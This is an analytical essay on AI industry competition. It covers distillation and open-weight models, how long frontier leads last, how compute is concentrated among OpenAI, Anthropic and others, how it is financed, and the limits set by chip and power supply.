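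Distillation is probably the most valuable of these channels to a follower with few chips, but the evidence on how much it helps is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation among other methods, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, a version with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% on a set of mathematics problems, against R1's 97.3%. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 29% on a harder test, against R1's 80%. Epoch AI guessed, with low confidence, that distillation lets a developer get the same results with several times less compute, but not ten times less. Reinforcement learning also seems to need the model's own trial and error, which another model's outputs can't fully replace.

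If distillation triples a follower's effective compute, a tenfold compute gap shrinks to 3.3-fold. With effective compute growing 24-fold a year, the lead-time formula gives a lag of 4.5 months instead of 8.7.

The outputs of a leading model are cheap. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from its Claude models, and according to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have obtained around 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text) this way. At the $1 per 100,000 tokens that OpenAI charged for GPT-4o in late 2024, those tokens would cost $1 million, less than 1% of what MiniMax spent on R&D compute in a year. A leader would therefore lose almost no revenue by refusing such a customer, but it would first have to identify that customer among all the others. It can also show only the model's answers and hide its reasoning, as OpenAI has done with its reasoning models.

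The law has so far offered little protection against distillation. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), a Japanese report on open-weight models, lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers model weights, so developers treat distillation as a breach of their terms of service. In late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released its open-weight Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations of illicit distillation and suggested sanctions or a ban on American companies using Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive then published a letter against restricting open models. By the end of that week, 235 companies had signed it, including Google and OpenAI, whose models are obvious targets for distillation.

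A follower can also rent the leader's model to do research. Suppose a leader builds three models in succession, each of which does much of the work of creating the next. A follower that rents the third can start on a fourth without having paid to develop the first two. If this is right, the software feedback loop doesn't automatically widen a lead, because followers can use each model the leader rents out to catch up.

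I think this argument shows that a follower can stay close, but not that it will get ahead. The leader has the third model before its customers do, so it can start on the fourth earlier. Renting the model also doesn't give the follower the leader's training methods or the chips to run experiments.

Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop" in which a laboratory with better internal models than its competitors makes faster progress on the next model, and may leave them further behind. The loop only works if the leader's internal models are better than the ones its competitors can rent. The leader could forbid customers to build competing AI, but this would be hard to enforce because most AI research looks like ordinary programming. It could limit how much any one customer uses, which would hurt rivals if automated research takes many copies of the model. Or it could keep its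 best models for itself and sell weaker ones, specialised ones, or only what its models produce.

### What withholding models would cost

Keeping the best models in-house would stop all of the renting and much of the distillation, but it is by far the most expensive defence because the leader gives up the sales that pay for its chips.

How much a leader gives up by withholding its best model depends on how close its competitors are. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported in July that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had been first on the company's index since 9 June, but that its lead had fallen from four points to one. The top three models came from three different laboratories and were within three points of each other. In that market, a leader that withheld its best model for a couple of months would lose first place.

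Open-weight models limit what a research leader could charge for the older models it still sold. In September 2026, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, reported that an open model came within two points of Claude Fable 5 at 30% of the price (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). Customers do pay for frontier models. Closed providers took 96% of model revenue on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, between May and September 2025, but eight of its ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights. If open models are four months behind, a leader that sells only four-month-old models would have to persuade customers to pay about three times the price of a comparable open model.

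Kokotajlo didn't expect this to be much of an obstacle. In 2019 he thought a leading project could live on money from investors or a parent company for about five years, and gave the example of DeepMind, which was losing roughly a billion dollars a year. That is much less plausible now for an independent company, because at Anthropic's level of spending in late 2026, a billion dollars pays for less than ten days of compute and infrastructure. A very rich parent company or a state could still support a project for that long.

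### What happened to GPT-4's lead

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and six months later Korinek and Vipra wrote that it had a significant technological lead. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that surpassed the original GPT-4 on a widely used leaderboard that ranks models by having people compare two models' answers. Several of these laboratories had published their models' weights.

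This doesn't mean that 16 laboratories had caught up with OpenAI, which had released seven updates in the meantime. On the leaderboard's scale, a model's chance of beating another in a single comparison is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

where Δ is the difference in their scores. OpenAI's best model scored 1,340 in November 2024 and the original GPT-4 scored 1,186, so the newer one would win about 71% of the time. Against Google's best model, which scored 1,303, it would win only 55% of the time. OpenAI was still first, although Anthropic had briefly taken the top spot in March 2024 and Google had taken it in August. So OpenAI's unbroken lead lasted about a year. Its commercial lead held up better, and Korinek and Vipra still found it well ahead in users and revenue. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold products based on OpenAI's models, had taken 69% of spending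 on generative AI, and Google had taken 7%.

Korinek and Vipra nevertheless thought the market might end up with very few firms. A developer pays a large fixed cost to create a model but only a small cost each time someone uses it, and it can adapt the same model to many industries, so larger developers have an advantage. As the fixed cost rises, a market of a given size can support fewer developers and moves closer to a natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve all customers more cheaply than several can.

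But the market is growing too. Suppose AI sales leave $100 billion a year to pay for development and each frontier developer needs $20 billion, so that five can survive. Spending on training compute had been growing about threefold a year. If each developer's total costs also triple, to $60 billion, only one can survive if the market stays the same size, but all five can if the market triples as well. Korinek and Vipra did not know whether costs or the market would grow faster.

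Some developers did drop out. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff as part of a $650 million licensing deal, and similar deals followed at Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra thought rising costs were an important reason. But in the same period, Elon Musk's xAI went from its founding to third place on the leaderboard in 17 months, so a newcomer willing to spend enough could still enter the market. There had been no broad consolidation by mid-July 2026, when six laboratories scored above 50 on Artificial Analysis's index, up from two in early June.

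Even if a shake-out leaves one company with a natural monopoly on selling AI, that company would have a monopoly on research only if its competitors also stopped doing research, but Google and Meta can fund theirs with advertising revenue.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models let us measure more regularly how long a lead lasts. Researchers can test them freely, and their developers generally have fewer chips than the leading closed laboratories. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

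For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, compared with three months in an earlier analysis that covered January 2023 to October 2025. The 2026 average rises to six months if the open model's estimated score has to be strictly higher than that of the model it is catching up with, which is a larger difference than the one between the two analyses.

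*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found that DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o came out.

The gap varies with the type of test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer gaps for hacking and for visual reasoning about furniture assembly than for its general index. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 public and private benchmarks and finds a much longer gap on the private ones. We would expect this if open-weight developers tune their models to the public tests.

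| Measure | How far open-weight models are behind | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General capability index, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter definition) | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks a model can complete, September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
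| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Best open-weight model, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |

It's unclear whether the gap between open and closed models is growing. Epoch AI found that it had widened slightly. Mozilla, an advocate of open models, calculated that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, versus 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in less than a year. I don't put much weight on this estimate, since small changes in either doubling time would change it a lot.

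All the gaps in the table are short, given how much less compute the followers have. By the lead-time formula, a tenfold compute advantage should give a lead of 8.7 to 15.4 months. The lead on the general index is only four to six months, so followers seem to make up at least a few months through distillation and copying. The comparison is rough because nobody knows exactly how much compute went into each open model.

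### Leads in unreleased models

These measurements compare models that people outside the laboratory can test. Epoch AI notes that leading closed laboratories don't always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and that its estimate may therefore understate the true gap. For any pair of equally capable models,

$$\text{true lead} = \text{gap between releases} + \text{leader's delay} - \text{follower's delay}$$

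where a delay is the time between finishing a model and releasing it. Suppose an open-weight model comes out four months after an equally good closed one. If the leader had kept its model for three months before releasing it and the follower had waited one month, the leader was really six months ahead.

The open-weight gap overstates the leader's lead over a follower that is already using a model but hasn't yet published its weights. @IT reports that developers now tend to wait longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, and that their reasons have shifted from safety reviews towards business. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, but took 96 days for Llama 3.1.

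Public measurements would be most misleading if the leader stopped releasing models. Followers would gradually match its last public model, and the measured gap would fall to zero even if the leader's real lead was growing. Past gaps are a poor guide to how fast followers would then catch up, because developers closed those gaps partly by distilling the leaders' outputs, and followers would have no new outputs to distill.

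### Capabilities that converge and capabilities that don't

A lead in compute can also stop mattering if the weaker model becomes good enough, even if no one catches up in compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) works out when this happens by comparing a frontier developer, which increases its spending exponentially, with the developer of a "meek" model, which spends the same amount every year. Better chips and algorithms make both developers' effective compute grow exponentially, but the frontier developer's grows faster.

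Let *P*(*C*) be performance with effective compute *C*, and let *a* and *b* be the yearly growth factors of the two developers, with *b* > *a* > 1. Fogelson and colleagues call a measure of performance "meek" if the gap always vanishes in the long run:

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \left[P(b^t C_0) - P(a^t C_0)\right] = 0$$

A measure of capability is "meek" if the gap between the two developers eventually closes, and "mighty" if it doesn't. Any measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers eventually approach the limit. A measure without a limit, provided its growth is well behaved, is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log *C*, where *C* is compute. That threshold is extremely low, so a capability that improves by the same small amount with every tenfold increase in compute is mighty.

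The same ability can look weak or strong depending on how we measure it. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so extra compute no longer raises a chess engine's win rate against humans. But extra compute still makes engines stronger against each other, so a phone isn't enough to beat the best engine.

AI agents that work through long tasks are a more important example. If a task has *n* independent steps and the model fails at each with probability ε, the longest task it can complete with probability *q* has about

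$$n \approx \frac{-\ln q}{\varepsilon}$$

steps. Suppose both developers start with an error rate of 10% per step. The follower halves its error rate every year, and the leader cuts its own to a third.

| Year | Follower's error rate | Leader's error rate | Difference, in percentage points | Leader's task length relative to follower's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.0% | 3.3% | 1.7 | 1.5 times |
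| 3 | 1.25% | 0.37% | 0.9 | 3.4 times |
| 5 | 0.31% | 0.04% | 0.3 | 7.6 times |

By year 5 the two models are almost equally reliable on a single step, but the leader's can complete tasks more than seven times as long. (The numbers only illustrate the pattern. With a standard scaling law, Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute.)

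Frontier research looks more like the mighty kind. It means going beyond every existing model, so a follower can't do it just by reaching a fixed level of ability, and it probably requires long chains of work in which errors add up. Fogelson and colleagues also mention contests in which only rank matters, so the leader keeps winning however small its advantage gets.

These results are about the long run, and they assume that everyone shares the same progress in chips and algorithms. A leader that keeps its algorithms secret slows its followers. If some progress is shared, the gap on a meek measure still closes eventually, but it usually grows first, and closing it may take so long that a takeoff could already be over.

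A research lead may not protect sales for long. The research firm RedMonk, in an analysis summarised by @IT, thought that users care mainly about whether a model is useful enough in practice, and that open-weight models passed that threshold between April and July 2026. If most customers feel this way, a leader could stay ahead in research and still lose much of the income that pays for it. Fogelson and colleagues argue that spending can keep growing exponentially only if revenue grows fast enough to justify it.

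## How much compute the leading developers hold, and what a dominant share would cost

A developer that wants most of the world's research compute has to get it from other companies, because the firms that train the best models own few of the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their chips. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use chips that belong to their parent companies, which also need them for search, advertising and, in Google's case, cloud customers.

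### Owners and users

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five largest hyperscalers, together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owned about a quarter and Meta about a tenth. *AI Chip Owners* explains that Epoch AI estimates how many chips each designer has sold, then allocates them to buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e), so a chip that can do 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100 counts as 2.3 H100e.

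Epoch AI's ownership figures are a poor guide to who trains frontier models, because they count a rented chip as belonging to the company that rents it out. Epoch AI therefore made separate estimates for the five developers it considers the largest users. The best evidence is for OpenAI, which has disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this power into chips by dividing it among the types of chip Nvidia was selling as OpenAI's fleet grew, then calculating how many of each type it could run. This gives 1.74 million H100e. Another estimate, based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, gives 1.64 million.

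The other estimates are weaker. Anthropic's rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW. That would be about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. The difference may be because Anthropic added capacity late in the year or used cheaper chips. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the main uncertainty is how the parent company divides its chips.

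| Developer | Compute used, end of 2025 (million H100e) | 90% range | Share of the world's working AI compute | Share of the five's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% | 10% |
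| All five | 6.13 | | 38% | 100% |

The world shares assume that 16 million H100e were running at the time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) derives that number from sales of about 20 million H100e, assuming installation takes three months. If installation takes six months, only about 12 million were running and the five developers used just over half of them, though Epoch AI thinks they probably used less than half. The rest of the world's AI compute is used to rank posts and advertisements, to run open-weight models, and for fields such as biology and robotics. Chinese developers use little of it. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, puts the leading Chinese laboratories other than ByteDance at 0.1 to 0.2 GW each.

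The last column of the table is a better guide to the required share than the column before it, because most of the world's AI chips aren't used for frontier research. OpenAI would have a little over a quarter of frontier research compute if all five developers put the same fraction of their chips into research, but the fractions differ. Anthropic used at least 66% of its compute spending for training, research and internal work in the first half of 2026, whereas OpenAI put about half of its compute into research and development in 2025. If Anthropic already had its 2026 split at the end of 2025, it had 0.79 million H100e for research, nearly as much as OpenAI's 0.87 million, although OpenAI's fleet was almost 50% larger.

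These figures are already old. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped Google-designed AI chips (TPUs) worth 2 million H100e, more than OpenAI's whole fleet nine months earlier. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $19 billion in the first nine months of the year and agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100e. Moving those chips to Anthropic would have increased its end-of-2025 fleet by a quarter and halved SpaceXAI's.

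Deals like that let a developer grow very quickly while building little itself. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). The disadvantage is that landlords can back out. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports from the company's stock market filing that either side can end the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice from early 2027. At full delivery, those agreements cost about $3.1 billion a month.

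Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) points out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic compute, resell its models and compete with it, and that Amazon and Google also invest in it. A developer that rented 60% of the world's compute would be dominant only as long as competitors like these preferred renting it their chips to keeping them for themselves.

### The drift towards two developers

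OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and they have been growing faster than the industry. Epoch AI worked out what would happen if this continued. If a group of developers starts with a share $s_0$ and multiplies its compute by $g_d$ each year while the world's compute multiplies by $g_w$, its share after *t* years is

$$s_t = s_0 \left(\frac{g_d}{g_w}\right)^t$$

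In the illustration, the pair starts with 20% of the world's compute. It quadruples its compute each year while the world's total triples, so its share grows by a third each year, reaching about 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five.

The pair would have to obtain a rapidly growing share of each year's new chips. If the world's stock triples in a year, two thirds of the chips running at the end of that year are new. To quadruple its own stock over the same year, the pair would need a share of the new chips one and a half times as large as the share of the world's stock it held at the start.

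| Year | Pair's share at the start of the year | Share of the year's new compute it must take | Patel's figures for OpenAI and Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 30% | about 30% (2026) |
| 2 | 27% | 40% | 40–50% (2027) |
| 3 | 36% | 53% | 70–80% (2028) |
| 4 | 47% | 71% | |
| 5 | 63% | 95% | |

By the fifth year, everyone else would get only 5% of new AI compute. Epoch AI called the illustration naive and did not offer it as a forecast. Once the pair holds most of the world's compute, its compute can't grow much faster than total chip production.

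At recent growth rates, the two companies' combined share would rise faster at first. Epoch AI cites forecasts that each will have 5 to 6 GW at the end of 2026, which suggests that each will roughly quadruple its compute during the year. If the world's compute grows 2.6-fold in that time, their combined share will rise from 18% to 28%. But the pace is sensitive to small changes in the growth rates. If the pair's compute grew threefold a year, in line with OpenAI's recent growth in spending, and the world's still grew 2.6-fold, their share would take almost five years to double.

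### Patel's forecast for 2028

In the 2026 interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Patel told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (no relation) that he expected Anthropic and OpenAI to control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028 if the trend continued. Each began 2026 with about 2 GW or slightly less and should end it with more than 5 GW. He expected the world to add 30 GW of AI compute in 2026, 50 GW in 2027 and about 70 GW in 2028, bringing the total to around 200 GW.

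Those numbers would give the pair a majority of the computing power, though not of the gigawatts. If it has 4 GW at the start of 2026 and then takes 30%, 45% and 75% of the capacity added in 2026, 2027 and 2028, it ends 2028 with 88 GW, or 44% of the total. Its share of computing power is larger because it would hold a large part of the newest chips, which Patel pointed out do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. If a watt installed in any year does twice as much as a watt installed the year before, the same 88 GW provides about 61% of the world's computing power.

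The result depends heavily on 2028. If the pair takes 45% of new compute that year, as in 2027, it ends with 42% of computing power. Patel was least sure about 2028. He thought taking 70% to 80% of new compute might drive prices very high, and he called 100 GW for the two companies together a very aggressive goal.

The companies would get their share by outbidding everyone else. Compute usually costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt per year. Patel said that Anthropic's revenue had reached $50 million per megawatt, so it could pay far more than a buyer with a weaker model. Anthropic's accounts support this for the chips that serve customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, almost seven times the $2.4 billion spent on serving customers.

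Anthropic can pay a very high price for its last few megawatts of compute while older contracts keep the rest cheap, but it can't yet pay that price for its whole fleet. In the second quarter of 2026, it took in $2.08 of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute, since most of its chips do research and bring in nothing directly. If the price of all its compute had doubled, compute would have taken 96% of its revenue.

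Other buyers also have good reason to keep their chips. According to Patel, anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on Nvidia hardware and earn more than the usual $10 million to $15 million per megawatt. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic might have to pay $25 million to $50 million to buy out such users on a large enough scale. Google, Meta or Amazon could also refuse to sell. RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) cites reports that Anthropic was already struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft because they increasingly saw it as a competitor. They were still selling to Anthropic, though, which by November had commitments of about $121 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon.

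Governments could break the trend in two ways. If they stop the leading companies from releasing their best models, customers will pay less for the models still on sale, and the companies will lose their advantage in bidding. Local bans on data centres would raise the cost of compute for everyone. Patel thought regulation was already slowing the American laboratories more than Chinese developers of open models.

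The illustration and the forecast can both be tested against the share of new compute that goes to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2027. A share of 40% or more would mean that both projections are on course. If the share is lower than the two companies' share of existing compute, perhaps 28%, their share of the total will be falling instead of rising.

Even if Patel is right, neither company would have a research monopoly through compute alone. If they split the 61% evenly, each would have about 30%. Their share of research compute would be higher if other owners kept using their chips for advertising and customer service. Patel estimated that a leading laboratory puts about 60% of its compute into research and development. If the two companies did that and everyone else put in 20%, the pair would have 82% of the world's research compute, or 41% each. Each would then have more than twice as much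 as all the smaller developers combined, but would still have a rival of equal size.

### Christiano's objection

In 2019, replying to Kokotajlo's argument that a single project might pull ahead, Paul Christiano doubted that a company could ever get a majority of the world's compute. He argued that if compute gives its owner power over everyone else, people should be willing to pay a great deal for it, and the world would spend a large fraction of its income on it. Whoever bought most of it would then account for a large part of the world's spending, and would be a coalition of states, too big to call a project. Otherwise, the market had priced compute far too low, which Christiano thought would need explaining.

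Christiano also considered a project that had a small share of the world's compute, but more than any rival. He argued that if this was enough to win, economies of scale must be enormous, and it would again be strange for the market to leave compute divided among many small projects. Kokotajlo replied that he had meant this case, and that he wasn't sure whether it implied such a market failure.

The first premise is not true yet. Epoch AI estimated that AI capital expenditure, which covers chips, data centres and the equipment that powers them, would approach $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. Buying half would cost about $500 billion a year, roughly 0.5% of world output. This is ten times OpenAI's planned $50 billion, although the two figures aren't quite comparable, because capital expenditure buys equipment that lasts for years and OpenAI's budget mostly goes to rent.

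Renting would cost less. Half of the world's working compute at the end of 2025 was 8 million H100e. If those chips used as much power per H100e as OpenAI's fleet, they would have needed about 8.7 GW.

| What the buyer gets | Approximate cost per year |
| --- | --- |
| Half the compute running at the end of 2025, rented at $10–15 million per megawatt | $90–130 billion |
| The same compute at $25–50 million per megawatt | $220–440 billion |
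| Half of all AI capital expenditure in 2026 | $500 billion |
| Half of Patel's forecast for AI capital expenditure in 2028 | more than $1 trillion |

A single company is close to being able to afford the cheapest option in the table. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything. By then, however, the same number of chips will be a much smaller share of the world total. A single developer can't afford half of 2026's capital expenditure, but a group of companies could. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the hyperscalers' combined AI spending for the year at nearly $700 billion. Controlling a majority of the world's compute in 2026 therefore requires something like an alliance of hyperscalers, but not the involvement of a state.

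The objection is partly right, because the price of compute rises with its value. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen about 30% that year, and said Anthropic and OpenAI were the likely cause. SpaceX had chips ready when Anthropic and Google urgently needed them, and sold capacity for $25 million to $40 million per megawatt. Patel expected chip and memory makers to raise their own prices in response, though not all at once.

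The amount of compute to be bought also rises. Patel thought that adding 100 GW a year would require $7 trillion to $10 trillion of annual capital expenditure, including new power plants and data centres. His interviewer put the upper end at nearly a tenth of the world economy. At that level, a buyer of half the new capacity would spend about 5% of world output, and Christiano's description of the buyer as a coalition of states would be reasonable. An actor can buy a majority for far less before everyone agrees on what compute is worth.

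Anthropic's accounts suggest that such an actor could exploit some underpricing. Anthropic takes in almost seven dollars for each dollar of compute it uses to serve customers, so that compute is worth much more to the company than it pays. Long contracts partly explain why the price of compute hasn't risen to close this gap. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, at prices that reflect what buyers expected then. In the third quarter of 2026, demand exceeded what it had booked, so it bought $5 billion of short-term compute at significantly higher prices, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). That was about half of its compute bill for the quarter. Its revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to roughly $1.70, as we would expect if the gap is starting to close.

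### Paying for the same share every year

A company that bought a majority of the world's AI computing capacity would have to keep buying to hold it. Epoch AI found that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a company with 50% that stopped buying would have about 15% after one year and less than 5% after two. Recent growth has been slower. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. With total capacity growing 2.6-fold a year, the same company would fall to 19% after one year.

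To hold 50% of all AI compute, a company has to buy half of the new compute every year, at that year's prices. This is because the total stock is growing so fast, not because chips wear out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* doesn't subtract retired chips from its total, since the last two years of shipments would make up most of the stock even if chips lasted forever.

Getting there from a small share is harder. If the world's compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, OpenAI, which starts with 11% of it, would need 74% of all new chips to reach 50%. If it bought every new AI chip, it would have 66% after one year and 87% after two, and would pass 90% about four months into the third year. Two years of world capital expenditure on AI come to at least $2 trillion. The only faster way is to take over chips that others are already using, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1.

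The same growth helps newcomers. A company with no chips that bought half of one year's new compute would end the year with 31% of the world's stock. A dominant developer therefore can't rely on its existing compute to keep out a rich rival.

Anthropic's share offering raised about $81 billion in November 2026, after Hindustan Times had reported that it could raise as much as $100 billion. Either sum is roughly one month of the world's AI capital expenditure. Patel's calculation uses a price of about $50 billion per gigawatt for servers and networking. At that price, $81 billion to $100 billion would equip 1.6 to 2 GW, or 5% to 7% of the capacity he expected the world to add in 2026.

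Reports before the listing put the company's value at between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. If it could have sold unlimited shares at that price, it would have had to sell a quarter to a third of the company to match half of the world's AI capital expenditure for a year. It could do that once or twice, though it would probably cost more the second time, so most of the money for a lasting majority has to come from customers or lenders.

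### From revenue to compute and back

More compute brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute. Anthropic has told investors that customers want more than it can supply, so each chip it adds to serve them increases sales. Chips used for research lead to better models, which customers will pay more for. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic earned only 50 cents in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute, and investors had to cover the difference. A year later it earned $1.82, enough to pay for all its compute, including the research chips, and leave money for staff, other costs and growth.

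But a chip can do only one of these jobs at a time. If Anthropic had moved half of its research compute to serving customers in the first half of 2026, and customers had paid the same prices for the extra service, it would have earned about $20 billion more. Patel expects the leading companies to put a growing share of their chips into research, because they think better models will be worth more than immediate profit. His interviewer suspected that shareholders would object, giving the example of a company with 20 GW that would lose $200 billion a year in sales by moving 10% of it from serving to research. Anthropic now has public shareholders, so this conflict may limit how much of its compute it can devote to research.

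Debt as well as revenue has financed Anthropic's rapid growth. Its compute spending has been rising about fourfold a year, so it needs next year's revenue to pay for next year's compute, and lenders let it spend some of that revenue early. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised sales were less than $9 billion.

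About $34.5 billion of this debt pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems. A company that exists only for this transaction borrows the money from investors led by funds that Apollo manages, buys the machines, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the loans, and if Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the machines. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Investors in the largest protected part receive 5.75% interest, while those without Broadcom's protection, who are also repaid last, receive 8.5%.

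The other $15.2 billion pays for five data centres in much the same way. A company called Fluidstack rents the buildings for Anthropic's use, and Google supports the rent. Anthropic doesn't need the cash to buy the equipment, and its suppliers get a larger market for their chips. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone hope to use the arrangement to finance more than 20 GW of capacity for several laboratories by 2028.

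Epoch AI concluded that finance is unlikely to be the first thing to limit the growth of frontier compute. The evidence comes from one company whose annualised sales rose from $9 billion to $47 billion within about five months, so it is weak evidence of how lenders would treat a laboratory whose sales disappointed them. Borrowing also helps competitors, because a smaller developer with a promising product and a supplier willing to guarantee its debts could use the same contracts, though it would probably pay more.

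### A financial bust

The loop can reverse if sales fall short, because much of the rent is due regardless. By November 2026, Anthropic had commitments of about $895 billion, of which around $70 billion falls due within 12 months. Its cash and short-term investments of $132 billion at the end of September could cover that first year without any revenue, but later years are riskier. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters report on an earlier total of $518 billion, about 80% of which Anthropic could not cancel or would have to pay regardless of use. In the later filing, Cape Fear Advisors counted $213.8 billion in commitments that were conditional or that one side could end.

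The hyperscalers that rent compute to AI developers are also financially stretched. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the five largest hyperscalers' capital expenditure was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. According to The AI Corner's summary of the interview, Patel's model puts capital expenditure at about $11 trillion from 2024 to 2029, with more than $5 trillion of it financed by credit.

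The chips would still work after a bust, so it matters who ends up with them. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant firms could absorb their rivals, as happened with the railroads, unless regulators act first. Anthropic's contracts show how this might begin. If Anthropic defaulted on its TPU lease, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the machines. If Fluidstack defaulted on a data centre, Google could in some cases take over the building. Google would then have space for more chips, a frontier laboratory to use them, and advertising revenue to cover the costs.

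A sale could also disperse compute among more users, even if ownership became more concentrated. Amazon and Microsoft would need new customers for any capacity that a failed developer left behind, and with demand low, they might rent it cheaply to universities, small laboratories and companies that run open-weight models. This is more likely if the hyperscalers are short of cash, since they couldn't afford to leave the chips idle or buy out their rivals.

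A rich company or a government that bought chips during a slump would pay less for a dominant share and would lose it more slowly, because a slump would also cut orders for new chips. If the world's stock grew by only 30% a year, a company with 50% that stopped buying would still have 38% a year later, compared with 19% at recent growth rates.

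## Chips, factories and electricity

A rich buyer can outbid others for existing chips, but can put new ones to use only as fast as factories make them and data centres get power. An AI chip goes through about half a dozen stages between the machine that prints its circuits and the data centre where it runs, and several of these stages have only one to three suppliers.

### From lithography machine to running chip

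Chip factories, called fabs, use light to print circuits onto silicon discs called wafers. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV lithography machines. Epoch AI estimates that advanced chipmaking equipment, most of it ASML's, takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. The fab then has to install the machines and learn to keep the share of defective chips low, so a major upgrade takes about two years, while a new fab takes four to five.

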